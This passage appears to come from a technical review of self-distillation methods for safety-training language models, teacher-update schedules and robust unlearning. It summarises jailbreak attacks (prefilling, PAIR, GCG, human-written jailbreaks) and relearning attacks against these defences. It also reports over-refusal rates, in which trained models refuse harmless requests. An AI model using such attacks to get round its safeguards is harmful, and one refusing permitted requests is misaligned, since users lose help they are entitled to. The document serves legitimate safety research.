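| Qwen3-8B | 83.3 / 84.0 | 79.3 / 84.3 | 96.1 / 83.3 | 96.4 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 55.8 / 61.2 | 68.3 / 59.8 | 69.2 / 57.6 | 78.1 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 67.0 / 73.0 | 78.9 / 69.5 | 90.8 / 71.1 | 93.1 / 71.8 |

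OPSA beat ThinkSafe on safety and reasoning for every model, by an average of 4.00 points on safety and 3.04 on reasoning. OPSA lowered the original models' average reasoning score by 0.4 points, while ThinkSafe lowered it by 3.5 and SafeChain by 4.5.

More than half of OPSA's reasoning lead over ThinkSafe comes from HumanEval, a programming test of 164 problems that each model attempted once. OPSA led by 8.7 points on HumanEval and by an average of 1.6 points on the other four tests.

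The combined safety score hides some of OPSA's weaknesses. With OPSA, Qwen3-1.7B refused 20.8% of the harmless requests in WildBenign, compared with 7.6% for ThinkSafe and none for the original model. On Qwen3-8B, OPSA gave harmful answers slightly more often than ThinkSafe (1.9% versus 1.1%), and it scored higher overall only because it refused fewer harmless requests.

In this test, ThinkSafe also lowered Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 79.1% to 69.8%. In its developers' own tests, accuracy fell only from 72.5% to 72.4%. The developers, Lee and colleagues, used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, while Fu and colleagues trained every weight. The LoRA version still gave harmful answers to 40% of HarmBench requests, compared with 8% for the fully trained one. So the safety tax also depends on how much training changes the model, even when the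 targets come from the same source.

### Attacks and an independent retest

Fu and colleagues then attacked the trained models, using 159 kinds of harmful request. OPSA did best against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. Prefilling succeeded on average 3.6% of the time against R1-Distill-1.5B trained with OPSA, compared with 14.3% when the model was trained with ThinkSafe. It never succeeded against Qwen3-1.7B or Qwen3-8B trained with OPSA. This fits the claim that OPSA mostly changes the beginning of an answer.

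The results for other attacks were mixed. PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request until it works, succeeded more often against OPSA than against ThinkSafe on three of the five models. Jailbreak prompts written by people succeeded 20.9% of the time against R1-Distill-8B trained with OPSA and 10.8% of the time against the same model trained with ThinkSafe. OPSA had the lower average attack success rate in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and attack.

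A low average success rate can also hide a weakness that a persistent attacker would find. Human-written jailbreaks succeeded 0.7% of the time against Qwen3-8B trained with OPSA, but at least one jailbreak worked for 61.6% of the harmful requests. For ThinkSafe, the figures were 1.4% and 90.6%.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, reran both methods from their published code on three models. The table also includes EOPSA, their own modification of the OPSA approach:

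| Model and method | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, original | 54.4% | 0.2% | 62.8% |
| ThinkSafe | 79.5% | 2.6% | 60.3% |
| OPSA | 88.7% | 10.6% | 59.9% |
| EOPSA | 91.2% | 6.2% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 71.4% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 93.0% | 2.8% | 74.1% |
| OPSA | 96.7% | 6.4% | 73.6% |
| EOPSA | 98.1% | 6.2% | 74.3% |
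| R1-Distill-7B, original | 45.2% | 1.4% | 66.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 70.4% | 4.2% | 64.8% |
| OPSA | 93.4% | 12.6% | 65.7% |
| EOPSA | 96.1% | 14.6% | 66.7% |

The retest confirms only that OPSA makes models safer than ThinkSafe does. All three models refused more harmless requests after OPSA than after ThinkSafe, and both Qwen models reasoned slightly worse.

Liu and colleagues also tried GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to find a string that makes the model start its answer by agreeing. The original Qwen3-4B resisted 79% of these attacks, ThinkSafe's version 88% and OPSA's only 63%. OPSA's result is surprising because it succeeded against prefilling, which also targets the start of the answer.

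### Does it matter who writes the samples?

Fu and colleagues credit OPSA's advantage to on-policy training, but OPSA and ThinkSafe also differ in other ways. OPSA trains on probabilities for every possible token, while ThinkSafe trains only on the tokens the frozen model wrote. OPSA also uses a stricter refusal instruction, adds an instruction for harmless requests, and has no filter.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that the fuller target accounts for part of the advantage. On Qwen3-0.6B, they changed ThinkSafe's loss for harmless requests so that the student matched all of the frozen model's token probabilities, still on answers that the frozen model had written. They compared this with an on-policy method much like OPSA, using ThinkSafe's shorter refusal instruction:

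| Method | Average failure rate | Reasoning | Hours, including data generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.1 |
| ThinkSafe with full probabilities on harmless answers | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.5 |
| On-policy, frozen teacher | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |

The modified ThinkSafe was safer than the on-policy method and reasoned almost as well, in less than a tenth of the time.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* provides a cleaner comparison, because it changes only which model writes the answers. The method is meant to extend a model's caution in English to languages in which it is less cautious. The student receives a harmful request in, say, Bengali. The frozen teacher also receives the English version, with an instruction to reason in English and reply in Bengali. Either model can write the training answers, and the loss is the same in both cases.

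| Model | Successful attacks, teacher writes | Student writes | Mathematics score, teacher writes | Student writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.4% | 5.9% | 60.4% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.9% | 10.0% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9% | 2.5% | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.9% | 2.0% | 55.9% | 58.1% |

On-policy training produced better safety and mathematics results on three of the four models. On a second set of harmful requests, each approach did better on two models. Fu and colleagues are therefore probably right that on-policy training helps, but it doesn't reliably improve every model.

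The same study tried giving the teacher a finished refusal, the nearest equivalent of a correct solution, in place of the English request and the instruction to reason. Llama 3's score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 48.2% to 18.6%, but did not change with the usual teacher. The proposed explanation is that the student learned a shortcut to the refusal instead of the reasoning behind it.

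### EOPSA: training on a few tokens

Liu and colleagues identify two faults in how OPSA and similar methods use the teacher. One concerns long answers. The teacher has to continue from whatever the student has written, and the longer an unsafe answer already is, the less often the teacher can steer it back to safety. The teacher's targets for later tokens may then be unsafe too, even though its weights are frozen.

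The other fault is that much of the loss has nothing to do with safety. About 8% of the tokens account for 80% of the gap between student and teacher, and 71% of those tokens reflect differences in grammar, wording or confidence that do not affect whether the model complies. Training on them alters the model's style, and possibly its reasoning, without making it safer.

EOPSA therefore limits the student's answers to 128 tokens at first and allows longer ones once the teacher can rescue at least 75% of the answers at the longer length. It also trains only at positions where the two models' most likely next words suggest a change of intention, such as "First" for the student and "But" for the teacher. A language model compiles the list of such words before training.

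On Qwen3-1.7B, the two restrictions left about seven training tokens per answer, compared with 654 without them. With the same training data and number of steps, the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely rose from 83.5% to 91.2%, and its reasoning score rose from 60.5% to 61.7%. Choosing the tokens contributed more than limiting the length.

This matched comparison is more informative than EOPSA's lead over OPSA, because EOPSA trained on 6,400 answers while OPSA's standard settings use about 120,000. EOPSA may have kept more of its reasoning partly because it trained less. EOPSA also refused more harmless requests than OPSA on R1-Distill-7B. Its loss covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't directly teach the student when to help.

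### Frozen and moving teachers

Most of these methods freeze the teacher, and only two of them report a test of that choice:

| Method | Teacher | Compared with another way of updating it? |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | Frozen | No |
| OPSA | Frozen | No |
| EOPSA | Frozen | Yes, with a periodic refresh |
| Multilingual self-distillation | Frozen | Yes, with EMA teachers at three speeds |
| PolicyAlign | EMA, m = 0.99 | No |

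In EOPSA's test, which left out its two restrictions, refreshing the teacher made the model safer but worse at reasoning. In the multilingual test, the fastest-updating EMA teacher severely damaged both safety and general ability.

*PolicyAlign* gives its teacher a written safety policy, such as one adapted from the US government's guidance on the risks of generative AI. GPT-5.4 writes requests that would break the policy. The method then selects the requests for which the policy matters most, using the score

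s = ℓ(student's answer) − ℓ(teacher's answer)

where ℓ is the average log probability per token that the student gives to an answer. A high score means that the student finds its own answer natural and the policy-guided one unlikely. The score does a similar job to OPSA's flip rate, but it ranks requests instead of instructions and needs no safety classifier. With the same amount of training, using the top-ranked requests instead of random ones raised the share of jailbreaks that Qwen2.5-7B resisted from 74.1% to 87.6%.

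PolicyAlign defines the teacher as a fixed reference model in its formulas but uses a moving average of the model's weights in its experiments. The runs last only 50 steps for general safety and 100 for medicine, law and finance. With m = 0.99, the original weights make up 61% of the teacher after 50 steps and 37% after 100. OPSA's main run lasts about 1,875 steps, after which such an average would contain almost none of the original weights. PolicyAlign's good results are therefore weak evidence of how a moving teacher would behave in a run as long as OPSA's.

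On Qwen2.5-7B, PolicyAlign reduced the jailbreak success rate from 62.3% to 12.4%, and the score on a mathematics test rose slightly, from 53.4% to 54.2%. Training instead on safe answers from an external model, the one that wrote the requests, gave a similar jailbreak rate of 13.7% but lowered the mathematics score to 40.4%. The share of harmless requests that the model answered fully fell from 94.4% to 88.8% with PolicyAlign and to 81.6% with the external answers.

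PolicyAlign's student became safer than its initial teacher, the original Qwen2.5-7B with the policy in its prompt. 33.3% of the jailbreaks still worked on that teacher. PolicyAlign's teacher improves along with the student, but that may not explain the result, because Liu and colleagues found that EOPSA's students also became safer than their frozen teachers. On Qwen3-1.7B, the student's gain in safety was 137% of the gain from the instruction alone.

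### Self-written data before fine-tuning

OPSA, ThinkSafe and PolicyAlign start from finished chatbots, which can already refuse. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses self-written data earlier in training, on base models that have learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. For each request, the base model writes a structured note on the user's goal, the relevant facts and the possible consequences of answering, then writes its reasoning and an answer. The model trains on about 200 million tokens of this material, which covers harmful requests and ordinary tasks.

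The data is less self-made than ThinkSafe's. The model writes each answer with access to a reference answer and a label marking the request as safe or unsafe. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then rejects material that is incoherent or disagrees with the label or the reference answer. The wording is therefore the model's own, but the reference answers and the filter are external.

To test whether the writer matters, Zhao and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, write the same kind of data. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, followed by the average score on tests of general ability:

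| Model | Sonnet's data | Own data | Sonnet's data, after fine-tuning | Own data, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11.9 / 59.7 | 8.4 / 58.6 | 10.9 / 58.8 | 8.9 / 60.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6 / 73.4 | 6.6 / 73.1 | 9.2 / 72.7 | 5.5 / 74.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0 / 77.8 | 4.9 / 77.1 | 5.8 / 78.9 | 3.4 / 78.1 |

Before fine-tuning, models trained on the two sources were similarly safe, though at the largest size the model trained on Sonnet's data was safer. After fine-tuning on a mixture of safety and general examples, the models that had trained on their own data were safer at every size. Two small Llama models were also safer and more capable when trained on their own data.

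Without this early stage, fine-tuning the base models on Sonnet's reasoning gave them 5 to 9 points more general ability than fine-tuning on their own. But Qwen3-4B then complied with 26.2% of harmful requests, compared with 11.4% when trained on its own reasoning. A base model can learn a lot from a stronger model, whereas training a finished reasoning model on SafeChain mainly risks weakening abilities it already has. The case for self-written targets is therefore stronger for models that are already capable.

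### Averaging weights without a teacher

Developers often fine-tune a safe model again for a new task, and this can weaken its refusals even when the new data is harmless. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, models that had learned safety early kept most of it. After fine-tuning on general examples alone, Qwen3-4B complied with 7.6% of harmful requests, compared with 5.5% when the examples included safety data.

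*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) found that an exponential moving average of the weights can also preserve refusals during ordinary fine-tuning of Llama models on harmless instructions, without any safety data. This is probably because the average retains part of the original model, as SDD's released image generator does. Better choices of learning rate, batch size and number of steps also reduced unsafe answers from 16% to about 5%, as measured by searching the answers for stock refusal phrases. This measure is crude because a model can apologise and then comply.

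This method still trains the model to match the written answers in the dataset, not outputs from the averaged weights, so errors in those weights cannot change the training target.

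## How often the teacher should be updated

The most careful tests of how often to update a self-teacher come from 2026 experiments that train language models in skills such as chemistry, mathematics and using software tools, not in safety. These experiments change the update rule and keep the rest of the training the same, which few safety studies do. Chemistry questions also have correct answers, which safety training often lacks, so researchers can check at every step whether the student is improving.

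### Twelve schedules on one chemistry task

Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 1,890 multiple-choice chemistry questions and tested it on 210 others. At each step, the student writes four answers to each of 16 questions. The teacher then computes token probabilities for each answer, with another of the student's correct answers to the same question in its prompt. If there is no other correct answer, the prompt includes any feedback the task provides instead. If there is no feedback either, the answer provides no training target. The experiment's appendix does not match Robert and Qader's description of this teacher as a past copy of the model with no privileged context.

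The runs differed only in how the teacher's weights followed the student's. The table gives the results after 100 steps. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and is zero when the model is certain of the next one. The last column is the average KL divergence between student and teacher during training.

| Teacher | Test accuracy | Final entropy | Average KL |
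|---|---|---|---|
| Refreshed every step | stopped at step 16 | – | – |
| Every 2 steps | 22.5% | 5.23 | 0.031 |
| Every 3 steps | 67.3% | 3.66 | 0.085 |
| Every 4 steps | 65.6% | 4.01 | 0.053 |
| Every 5 steps | 65.3% | 3.55 | 0.064 |
| Every 8 steps | 59.6% | 2.64 | 0.004 |
| Every 10 steps | 66.9% | 0.84 | 0.025 |
| Every 20 steps | 62.9% | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| Every 50 steps | 75.5% | 0.42 | 0.005 |
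| Frozen | 69.7% | 0.17 | 0.008 |
| EMA, m = 0.9 (α = 0.1) | 64.5% | 2.25 | 0.005 |
| EMA, m = 0.96 (α = 0.04) | 71.3% | 1.86 | 0.022 |

The model with a teacher refresh every two steps scored below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, probably because many of its answers had grown so long that they reached the length limit before naming an option.

Guo and colleagues conclude that training is stable when the teacher stays completely frozen for long enough between updates. Final entropy supports this, since it falls almost steadily as the interval grows. Accuracy supports it much less, because updating every 3 steps beat updating every 20, and a teacher that was never updated beat every periodic schedule except the 50-step one, which did best. Each result also comes from a single run. Training lasted only 100 steps, so the 50-step schedule made just one update that could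 affect it, at step 50.

### Three failures

Suppose an unlucky series of training questions shifts the student's behaviour by one unit for ten steps. A frozen teacher keeps its old target and pulls the student back. A teacher refreshed at every step copies the whole error at once, so its weights provide no correction. An EMA teacher with m = 0.96 closes 4% of the gap at each step and has absorbed about a third of the error after ten. A teacher refreshed every 50 steps absorbs none of the error if it falls between two refreshes, which happens four times out of five. Otherwise, it copies the error in full and keeps it for the next 50 steps.

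Two runs in the experiment failed because their answers grew too long. In the run that refreshed the teacher at every step, answers passed 8,000 tokens by step 10, close to the limit of 8,192, and the researchers stopped the run six steps later. In the run that refreshed it every two steps, the average answer grew from about 2,555 tokens at step 87 to 6,690 at step 88. Nobody measured accuracy during either run, so it may have dropped before the answers grew long.

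The other two failures appeared only when Guo and colleagues extended training to 300 steps:

| Teacher | Final accuracy | Best accuracy during the run | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refreshed every 50 steps | 0.0% | 74.4% | 0.53 |
| EMA, m = 0.96 | 71.3% | 79.8% | 3.02 |
| Frozen from the start | 72.5% | 73.8% | 0.16 |
| Refreshed every 50 steps, then frozen at step 100 | 76.5% | 76.8% | 0.42 |
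| Refreshed only after progress | 80.6% | 80.9% | 0.78 |

The EMA teacher failed slowly. Its student's entropy rose from about 0.7 to 3.0, and accuracy fell from its peak and did not recover. The original weights make up 13% of this teacher after 50 steps and 2% after 100, so for most of the run it retained very little of the original model to counteract gradual drift.

The 50-step schedule, which had performed best in the shorter comparison, failed suddenly. Accuracy peaked at step 187, was zero at step 189 and never recovered. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the refresh at step 150, which copied the student while its entropy was unusually high, at about 0.98. The refreshes at steps 200 and 250 then copied a model that was already producing repetitive text. The timing alone does not prove this explanation, but it is more convincing because the run with the teacher frozen at step 100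 had no later refreshes and did not collapse. The 50-step schedule collapsed in all three runs on chemistry, between steps 189 and 230, and in all three on a similar set of biology questions, between steps 120 and 170.

### Matching the teacher's average age

A teacher refreshed every 50 steps differs from a faster one in two ways: its weights are older on average, and they stay still between refreshes. To separate the two, Guo and colleagues chose the EMA rate so that both teachers would have the same average age. With a refresh every M steps, the teacher's weights are on average (M − 1)/2 steps behind the student's, or 24.5 steps for M = 50. The average age of the weights in an EMA teacher is

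m/(1 − m)

which is 24 steps for m = 0.96. Since the periodic teacher did better over 100 steps, with a steadier entropy, they conclude that age is not what matters.

The two teachers' ages match less closely than the formula suggests, because it assumes an average that has been running for a long time, and this one starts from the original model. After t steps its average age is m(1 − mᵗ)/(1 − m), which averages about 18 steps over the 100-step run. The periodic teacher was therefore somewhat older, as well as being updated less often. The 300-step runs are better evidence, because the ages match more closely there and the two teachers still failed in completely different ways.

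Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, ran a similar test on competition mathematics, using the same training method. They compared an EMA teacher with m = 0.95 to one that stays frozen for ten steps and then moves 40% of the way to the student. Both absorb the same share of a lasting change in the student over ten steps, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is 0.40. The scores are averages over five tests of mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge:

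| Teacher | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 67.4% |
| EMA, m = 0.95 | 65.3% |
| Moves 40% of the way every 10 steps | 71.8% |
| Frozen | 71.9% |
| Copies the student every 10 steps | 72.9% |

Of the teachers that were updated during training, the one that copied the student completely had the most recent weights, 4.5 steps old on average, compared with about 12 for the EMA teacher in a run of this length. It also had the best score. So the damage came from updating the teacher at every step, not from using a recent one. But these runs lasted only 50 steps, and the 50-step schedule did not ruin the chemistry and biology models until at least step 120.

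### Refreshing only after progress

The best schedule in the 300-step comparison has no fixed interval. Guo and colleagues call it consolidation-gated teacher refresh, or CGTR. Every five steps, the training program checks three conditions and copies the student into the teacher only if all of them hold:

1. At least 30 steps have passed since the last refresh.
2. The share of correct training answers over the last five steps is more than 5 percentage points higher than it was at the last refresh.
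3. The longest answer of the last five steps is at most 3.2 times as long as the average one.

The first condition gives the teacher time to correct the student. The second keeps the program from copying a student that has got worse or changed by chance, since random variation in the five-step average is only about 2 points. The third blocks a refresh when a few answers have started to become too long, which can happen before the average changes.

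In the chemistry run, the rule refreshed the teacher at steps 45, 85 and 130. By the third refresh the student was answering 84.4% of its training questions correctly, so the next refresh required more than 89.4%, which it never reached. The teacher stayed frozen for the remaining 170 steps, and test accuracy still rose from 75.2% to 80.6%. Under this rule the refreshes must eventually stop, because each one requires accuracy to rise by more than 5 points and accuracy cannot exceed 100%. There can be at most 20 refreshes, however long training lasts. A constant shift can therefore accumulate only a limited number of times, whereas with a fixed interval it accumulates for as long as training continues.

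Removing the conditions one at a time shows that the second matters most:

| Version | Refreshes | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 3 | 80.6% |
| Without the 30-step minimum | 12 | 73.1% |
| Without the progress condition | 6 | 0.0%, after a collapse at step 218 |
| Without the length condition | 4 | 77.1% |

Guo and colleagues fixed these thresholds on the chemistry task before trying the rule on others. On all of those other tasks, the rule's final score was higher than those of the EMA teacher and the 50-step schedule, though not always by much. In biology, the rule scored 48.5% and the EMA teacher 47.1%, a difference of less than one question on a 50-question test. The rule scored 70.3% to the EMA teacher's 66.0% in physics, and 53.6% to 48.1% in tool use.

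The gated rule did not prevent every decline. Its biology student peaked at 57.3% and its tool-use student at 64.3% before their scores fell. The EMA students peaked almost as high, at 56.9% and 64.1%. On these two tasks, a developer who releases the best saved checkpoint would gain very little from the gated rule, while one who releases the last checkpoint would gain more.

Another weakness is that the rule measures progress on the training questions. Over 300 steps the student sees each chemistry question about two and a half times, so memorised answers would also count as progress. Safety training would need a substitute for the correct answers. If the program counted only refusals of harmful requests, a student that refused everything would pass and become the next teacher, so the measure would also have to include helpful answers to harmless requests.

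### Three studies, three recommendations

Shenfeld and colleagues recommend an EMA teacher. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a worked example in the teacher's prompt and compared three ways of setting the teacher's weights. The frozen teacher was stable but gave consistently weaker results because it did not benefit from what the student had learned. When the current model was the teacher, small random changes in token probabilities grew through feedback between teacher and student until training diverged. The EMA teacher was stable and gave the best final results. They report this comparison only as a plot and don't name the task. In their main experiments, they chose among rates of α = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. The model's accuracy rose from 42.9% to 70.6% on tool use and from 32.1% to 70.2% on chemistry questions.

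*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* recommends keeping the teacher frozen. Its comparison used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, and about 14,000 mathematics problems. The frozen teacher did better than an exponential moving average (EMA) teacher with α = 0.05, although this result appears only as a plot.

The explanation is the feedback loop described earlier, in which each updated teacher is more confident than the last. In the paper's measurements on 100 hard problems, the model used words of hesitation such as "wait" and "maybe" 182.5 times per answer when it solved the problems by itself, but only 8.8 times when its prompt included a full solution. Its answers also shrank from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900. During training, the student and teacher disagreed about these words far more than average, 6.8 times as much for one form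 of "Hmm", so the loss penalizes them most.

In *Denser ≠ Better*, the best update rate depended on the training task. For mathematics, α = 0.01 gave the best overall results, while α = 0.02 and 0.05 led to a late rise in entropy and in the divergence between student and teacher. After 50 steps, 61% of the teacher's average still consists of original weights at α = 0.01, but only 8% at α = 0.05. For tool use, the frozen teacher was best.

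The next table collects the results for which both studies give numbers. Each model was tested on the subject of its training.

| Training task | Steps | EMA rate α | Original model | Frozen teacher | EMA teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry (Guo and colleagues) | 100 | 0.04 | – | 69.7% | 71.3% |
| Chemistry (Guo and colleagues) | 300 | 0.04 | – | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| Science (Wang and colleagues) | 50 | 0.05 | 50.5% | 69.5% | 72.3% |
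| Tool use (Wang and colleagues) | 50 | 0.05 | 48.9% | 55.5% | 52.8% |
| Programming (Wang and colleagues) | 20 | 0.05 | 56.4% | 64.2% | 62.1% |
| Mathematics (Wang and colleagues) | 50 | 0.05 | 32.7% | 56.4% | 34.4% |

### What could reconcile them

Sorting the results by subject removes much of the disagreement. In short runs on science questions, the EMA teacher was slightly better than the frozen one in both studies. In mathematics, a rate of 0.05 was worse than freezing in both studies that tried it. This would make sense if updating the teacher amplifies whatever the privileged context teaches. Learning to answer briefly and confidently is mostly useful for science questions, and a teacher built from a student that has learned this reinforces the habit. In mathematics, the same habit removes the doubts that help the model notice its mistakes.

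The variety of the problems may explain why brevity helps in chemistry and harms in mathematics. The chemistry questions come in only six types. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* also trained Qwen3-8B on sets of 1 to 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly raised the training score and made answers as much as eight times shorter. With 512, shorter answers began to hold the score back compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, which only rewards correct answers. On problems from other sources, the students did worse than the original model, and those trained on the fewest problems did worst. All these runs used a frozen teacher, so they support the explanation of why the signal is good or bad but do not test how updating the teacher changes it.

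The two mathematics studies also disagree about whether self-distillation helps. With a frozen teacher, accuracy on competition problems rose from 32.7% to 56.4% in the study by Wang and colleagues, but fell by about 40% of its original value in the other. Answer length is a likely reason. Wang and colleagues limited training answers to 14,336 tokens, and if their tests had the same limit, a model that reasons more briefly would finish more of its answers. Training on science questions also raised their mathematics score to 55.6%, and training on tool use raised it to 47.7%, which is consistent with this explanation. The other study allowed 38,912 tokens in its tests, so there was less to gain from shorter answers.

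Which teacher looks better also depends on the checkpoint. In the 300-step chemistry runs, the EMA teacher's student scored 6 points higher than the frozen teacher's student when each was at its best, but about 1 point lower at the end. Shenfeld and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best score on separate validation questions, which favours a teacher that does well before it drifts. Their good results are not limited to very short runs, because their medical training set has about 20,000 examples, which takes at least 310 steps even with the largest batches they tried.

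Finally, the same α can update the teacher at different speeds in different experiments. One step covers 64 answers in the chemistry experiment, 256 in Wang and colleagues' and 2,048 in the mathematics study that favours freezing, so the student can change by very different amounts before the teacher is updated. Robert and Qader point out that computer vision researchers adjust the EMA rate when they change the batch size, and that nobody has tested such an adjustment for a language model's teacher.

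### Several tasks in a row

A model in use may need several rounds of training, and here too the results conflict. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on three skills in turn with an EMA teacher, and it kept each skill while learning the next. Wang and colleagues trained on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. With α = 0.05, the model collapsed after the third task and its scores stayed near zero. With the frozen teacher, it did not collapse completely, but it ended up solving only 9.9% of the tool-use tasks, down from 48.9% before any training. Reinforcement learning left the model better than the original on every group of tests. Part of that difference may come from its learning rate, which was a tenth of the one used for self-distillation.

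Wang and colleagues also prove that self-distillation changes a model more than the task requires. Let P₀ be the original model's distribution of answers and P the distribution that the teacher's targets lead to. Among all distributions with the same success rate as P, let Q be the one closest to P₀. It makes correct answers more likely as a group but keeps their original proportions to one another, and does the same for wrong answers. Then

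KL(P‖P₀) = KL(Q‖P₀) + KL(P‖Q)

The last term, the unnecessary change, is above zero whenever the teacher gives more probability to some correct answers than to others, for instance because the solution in its prompt uses a particular method or layout. This is also true of a frozen teacher, so freezing the weights cannot remove the unnecessary change and only keeps later targets from building on it.

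### Warning signs

The average score did not predict the worst failure in these experiments, since the chemistry student performed best two steps before its accuracy fell to zero. Entropy is also hard to interpret. After 300 steps, the failed model had an entropy of 0.53, between those of two working models (0.42 and 0.78). When the teacher was refreshed every three steps, entropy reached 3.66 while the model still answered 67% of the questions correctly.

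The length of the longest answers can give an earlier warning than the average length. In the run with a refresh every two steps, the ratio of the longest answer to the average one began to grow about 12 steps before the average length jumped. There are also false alarms. Early in training, one to three of the 64 answers in a step sometimes reached the limit while the rest were short, and nothing followed. The ratio falls again once most answers are long, so it is useful as a warning only before then. With an average of 6,690 tokens and a limit of 8,192, it cannot exceed about 1.2.

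Some failures don't make answers longer. The gated rule still collapsed when it kept its length check but lost its progress condition. In the mathematics runs that lost accuracy, answers became shorter. A chatbot that drifts towards refusing everything would probably also write shorter answers, so a developer should watch for both longer and shorter answers.

The divergence between student and teacher is more informative as a pattern over time than as an average. In the 100-step comparison, the average was 0.005 both for the best schedule and for the EMA teacher with m = 0.9, which scored 11 points lower. Guo and colleagues look for a short spike after each refresh, which they take as a sign that the student can learn something from the new teacher. If there is no spike and entropy then grows, the teacher has probably copied the student's drift. An EMA teacher has no separate refreshes, but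 its divergence curve can still help. Wang and colleagues saw the divergence rise late in training with the two fastest EMA teachers, decline slowly with the frozen teacher, and fluctuate within limits when they refreshed the teacher every ten steps.

None of these measures shows whether the model has lost some of its ways of solving problems. Researchers test for that with pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both average 50%, but with 16 attempts at each problem, the first solves nearly all of them and the second still solves half.

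Robert and Qader cite measurements by Nicolicioiu and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, where self-distillation raised the success rate for a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered it for 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. The self-distilled model had higher entropy than a version trained with reinforcement learning, even though the latter kept more variety in its solutions. By contrast, the students trained by Shenfeld and colleagues did better than the original model at every number of attempts up to 128, so they probably had not merely become more consistent at problems the original could already solve.

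## What a model keeps after its outputs match the target

A student model trained until it matches a good, fixed target may still be able to do what the developer wanted to remove. The loss compares outputs, so a low loss is weak evidence about what the model could produce after a bit more training. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested how much this matters using a teacher as close to perfect as a target can be.

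### A perfect outside teacher

The experiments used small language models trained from scratch, so each model's training data was known exactly. The first experiment aimed to remove Korean from a model with 100 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The ideal teacher had the same design but was trained only on the English. The second experiment used models with 300 million parameters and aimed to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

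Each ideal teacher then trained two students, one starting from the original model and one from random weights. The training text included the unwanted material, so the students also learned how a model without the ability responds to it. Both students ended with almost no KL divergence from their teacher.

The researchers then tested relearning by training both students and the teacher on the unwanted material for 500 steps at ten learning rates, recording the best result an attacker could have had at each point. The student that started as the original model recovered the ability quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the teacher, which had never had it. One of the researchers later said that even the teacher reached about 50% accuracy on multiplication and division under this attack, so relearning speed is informative only when compared with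 that of a clean model.

The loss partly explains why a model can keep an ability that its outputs no longer show, since the gradient is zero once the student's probabilities match the teacher's. A model that can multiply might stop giving the answers because of a small change in how its later layers use the computed product, and an attacker would only have to reverse that change.

Using an external reference doesn't stop the student from keeping old knowledge, because that knowledge is in its starting weights, not in the target. The same concern applies to unlearning methods that edit a model's own predictions, since they also start from the original weights. Self-made targets change the model less, but this also means it keeps more of what it knew.

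### Distilling into new weights

No developer has the ideal teacher, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary unlearned model. Their procedure, Unlearn-and-Distill, has two steps:

1. Suppress the ability in the original model with an existing unlearning method.
2. Train a new model of the same design, starting from random weights, to match the suppressed model's predictions on the original training text.

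One method for the first step trains the model towards a uniform guess on the unwanted material. In ten steps, it lowered accuracy on multiplication and division from 86.8% to 1.3%, and on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%. The suppressed model relearned the unwanted material quickly. The new model distilled from it relearned much more slowly, in some tests almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

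The first step needs labels for less than 0.01% of the training text, and the second needs none. But the second step takes as many updates as the original training did. To reduce this cost, the researchers damage the suppressed model instead of replacing it:

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

Here N is random noise, β sets its size, and α controls how much of the old model is lost. UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) then repairs the damaged model by distilling from the suppressed one. A larger α makes relearning slower and the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute. It also resisted relearning better than the other methods tested, including *UNDIAL*.

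The results were weaker on a realistic task. The researchers tried to remove knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks from Gemma-2-2B, an openly released model with 2 billion parameters. UNDO slowed relearning, but the model's general knowledge score was 4.88% lower, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The repair used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training, which the researchers suspect was too little.

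In a later discussion of the paper, a critic noted that UNDO needed about 30% of the compute of full training to get halfway to the robustness of training on filtered data. One of the researchers replied that nobody had been able to trade compute for robustness this way before, and that the extra compute is small for companies that already distill large models into ones that are cheaper to run. The lead researcher has since argued that robust unlearning may always take a lot of compute, because a network does not store an ability in a separate place from which it could be cut out. He considers heavy damage to the weights necessary but not sufficient for robust removal.

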